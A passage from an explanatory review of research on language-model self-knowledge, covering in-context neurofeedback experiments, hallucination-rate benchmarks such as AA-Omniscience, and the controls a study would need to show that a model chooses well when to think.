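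Aoki and colleagues had a model repeat one sentence for 50 turns. After each turn it received only a score from 0 to 100, computed from its internal state, and it had to raise this score without being told what the score measured. As controls, they ran the same sessions with reversed scores and with random scores. In their main example, the internal reading rose in all three conditions, so without the controls, researchers could have mistaken this drift for self-control. Across four models, three datasets and five depths in the network, 45 of 120 comparisons showed a significant effect in the right direction. All the effects were small, less than half a standard deviation, and concentrated in one model and one dataset.

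*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok et al., 2026) found that sentences written by another model could move a model's readings as far as sentences the model wrote itself. When the sentence was fixed, 3 of 10 models showed a small but consistent effect.

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that changed a model's internal state but kept the text the same. The model's report often changed too, which pattern-matching on the text alone can't explain. But a model's output always depends on its internal states, so a changed report doesn't require a separate process that monitors them.

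For deciding when to think, a model's ability to report its internal states matters more than its ability to control them. A model that can't raise an arbitrary measure of its internal activity on request might still detect that it is unsure of an answer.

### Guessing rates

A more everyday measure of self-knowledge is how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics and lets a model decline to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses it to calculate a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model doesn't get right, this is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining.

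A low rate doesn't by itself show that a model can identify the questions it can't answer. Suppose three models could each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly but differed in when they declined to answer.

| When the model declines | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| Half the time, at random | 25 | 25 | 50 | 33% |
| Whenever it would be wrong | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0% |

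Declining half of the questions at random cuts the rate by two thirds without any self-knowledge, but also loses half of the right answers. In one ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only a billion weights, had the lowest rate, 1%, and the next two lowest were 12% and 13%. MiniCPM5-1B is unlikely to have the best self-knowledge, and probably just declines most questions. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in that ranking, 67%.

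How often a model guesses depends on both its willingness to answer and its ability to detect its own uncertainty. To separate the two, researchers would have to make each model answer the questions it declined. If it answered those as accurately as the questions it had chosen to answer, its refusals would be unrelated to what it knows. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) treats producing a right answer and noticing whether an answer is right as separate abilities, which ordinary benchmarks don't distinguish.

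### What a convincing study would need

To show that a switch chooses well, a study needs these controls:

1. The fast mode has to be fast. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B used an average of 4,062 tokens on competition maths with thinking turned off, against 11,394 with it on. A switch between these modes chooses between a moderate amount of reasoning and a lot.
2. The comparison should include each mode alone and a random mix that uses the same number of tokens. If the model has several levels of effort, the random mix should include them all.
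3. The questions should include some that the fast mode solves, some that only the slow mode solves, some that neither solves and some that thinking makes worse. A test without the last two rewards a model for thinking whenever a question looks hard.
4. The price of thinking and the value of a right answer should vary independently of difficulty, as the points did in the exam experiment. A switch that ignores them is not weighing gains against costs.
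5. The test has to be large enough, with several runs per question. On 30 questions, the standard error of a score of 80% is about 7 points, so the 86% switch in the worked example would be indistinguishable from a coin.

These controls are enough for an engineer who only wants to save computation, and a switch that passes them may rely entirely on surface cues. The claim that a model monitors itself needs further ones:

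1. A simple program that sees only surface features should make the same predictions, to see how far they go. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) used word frequencies and text lengths for this purpose. Changing the surface of a question without changing its difficulty, for example by adding a few mathematical words, tests the same thing from the other side.
2. Another model should predict the first model's success from the same questions, with a separate analysis of those on which the two models' results differ.
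3. The researchers should check predictions against what the model does. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), models sort questions by how hard they expect to find them, and the researchers compare the order with the tokens each model uses and the answers it gets right when it takes the questions one at a time.
4. The model's choice should change when researchers alter its internal signal of confidence and leave the text unchanged. An equally large change in an unrelated direction should have no such effect, since otherwise the model may simply be reacting to the disturbance.
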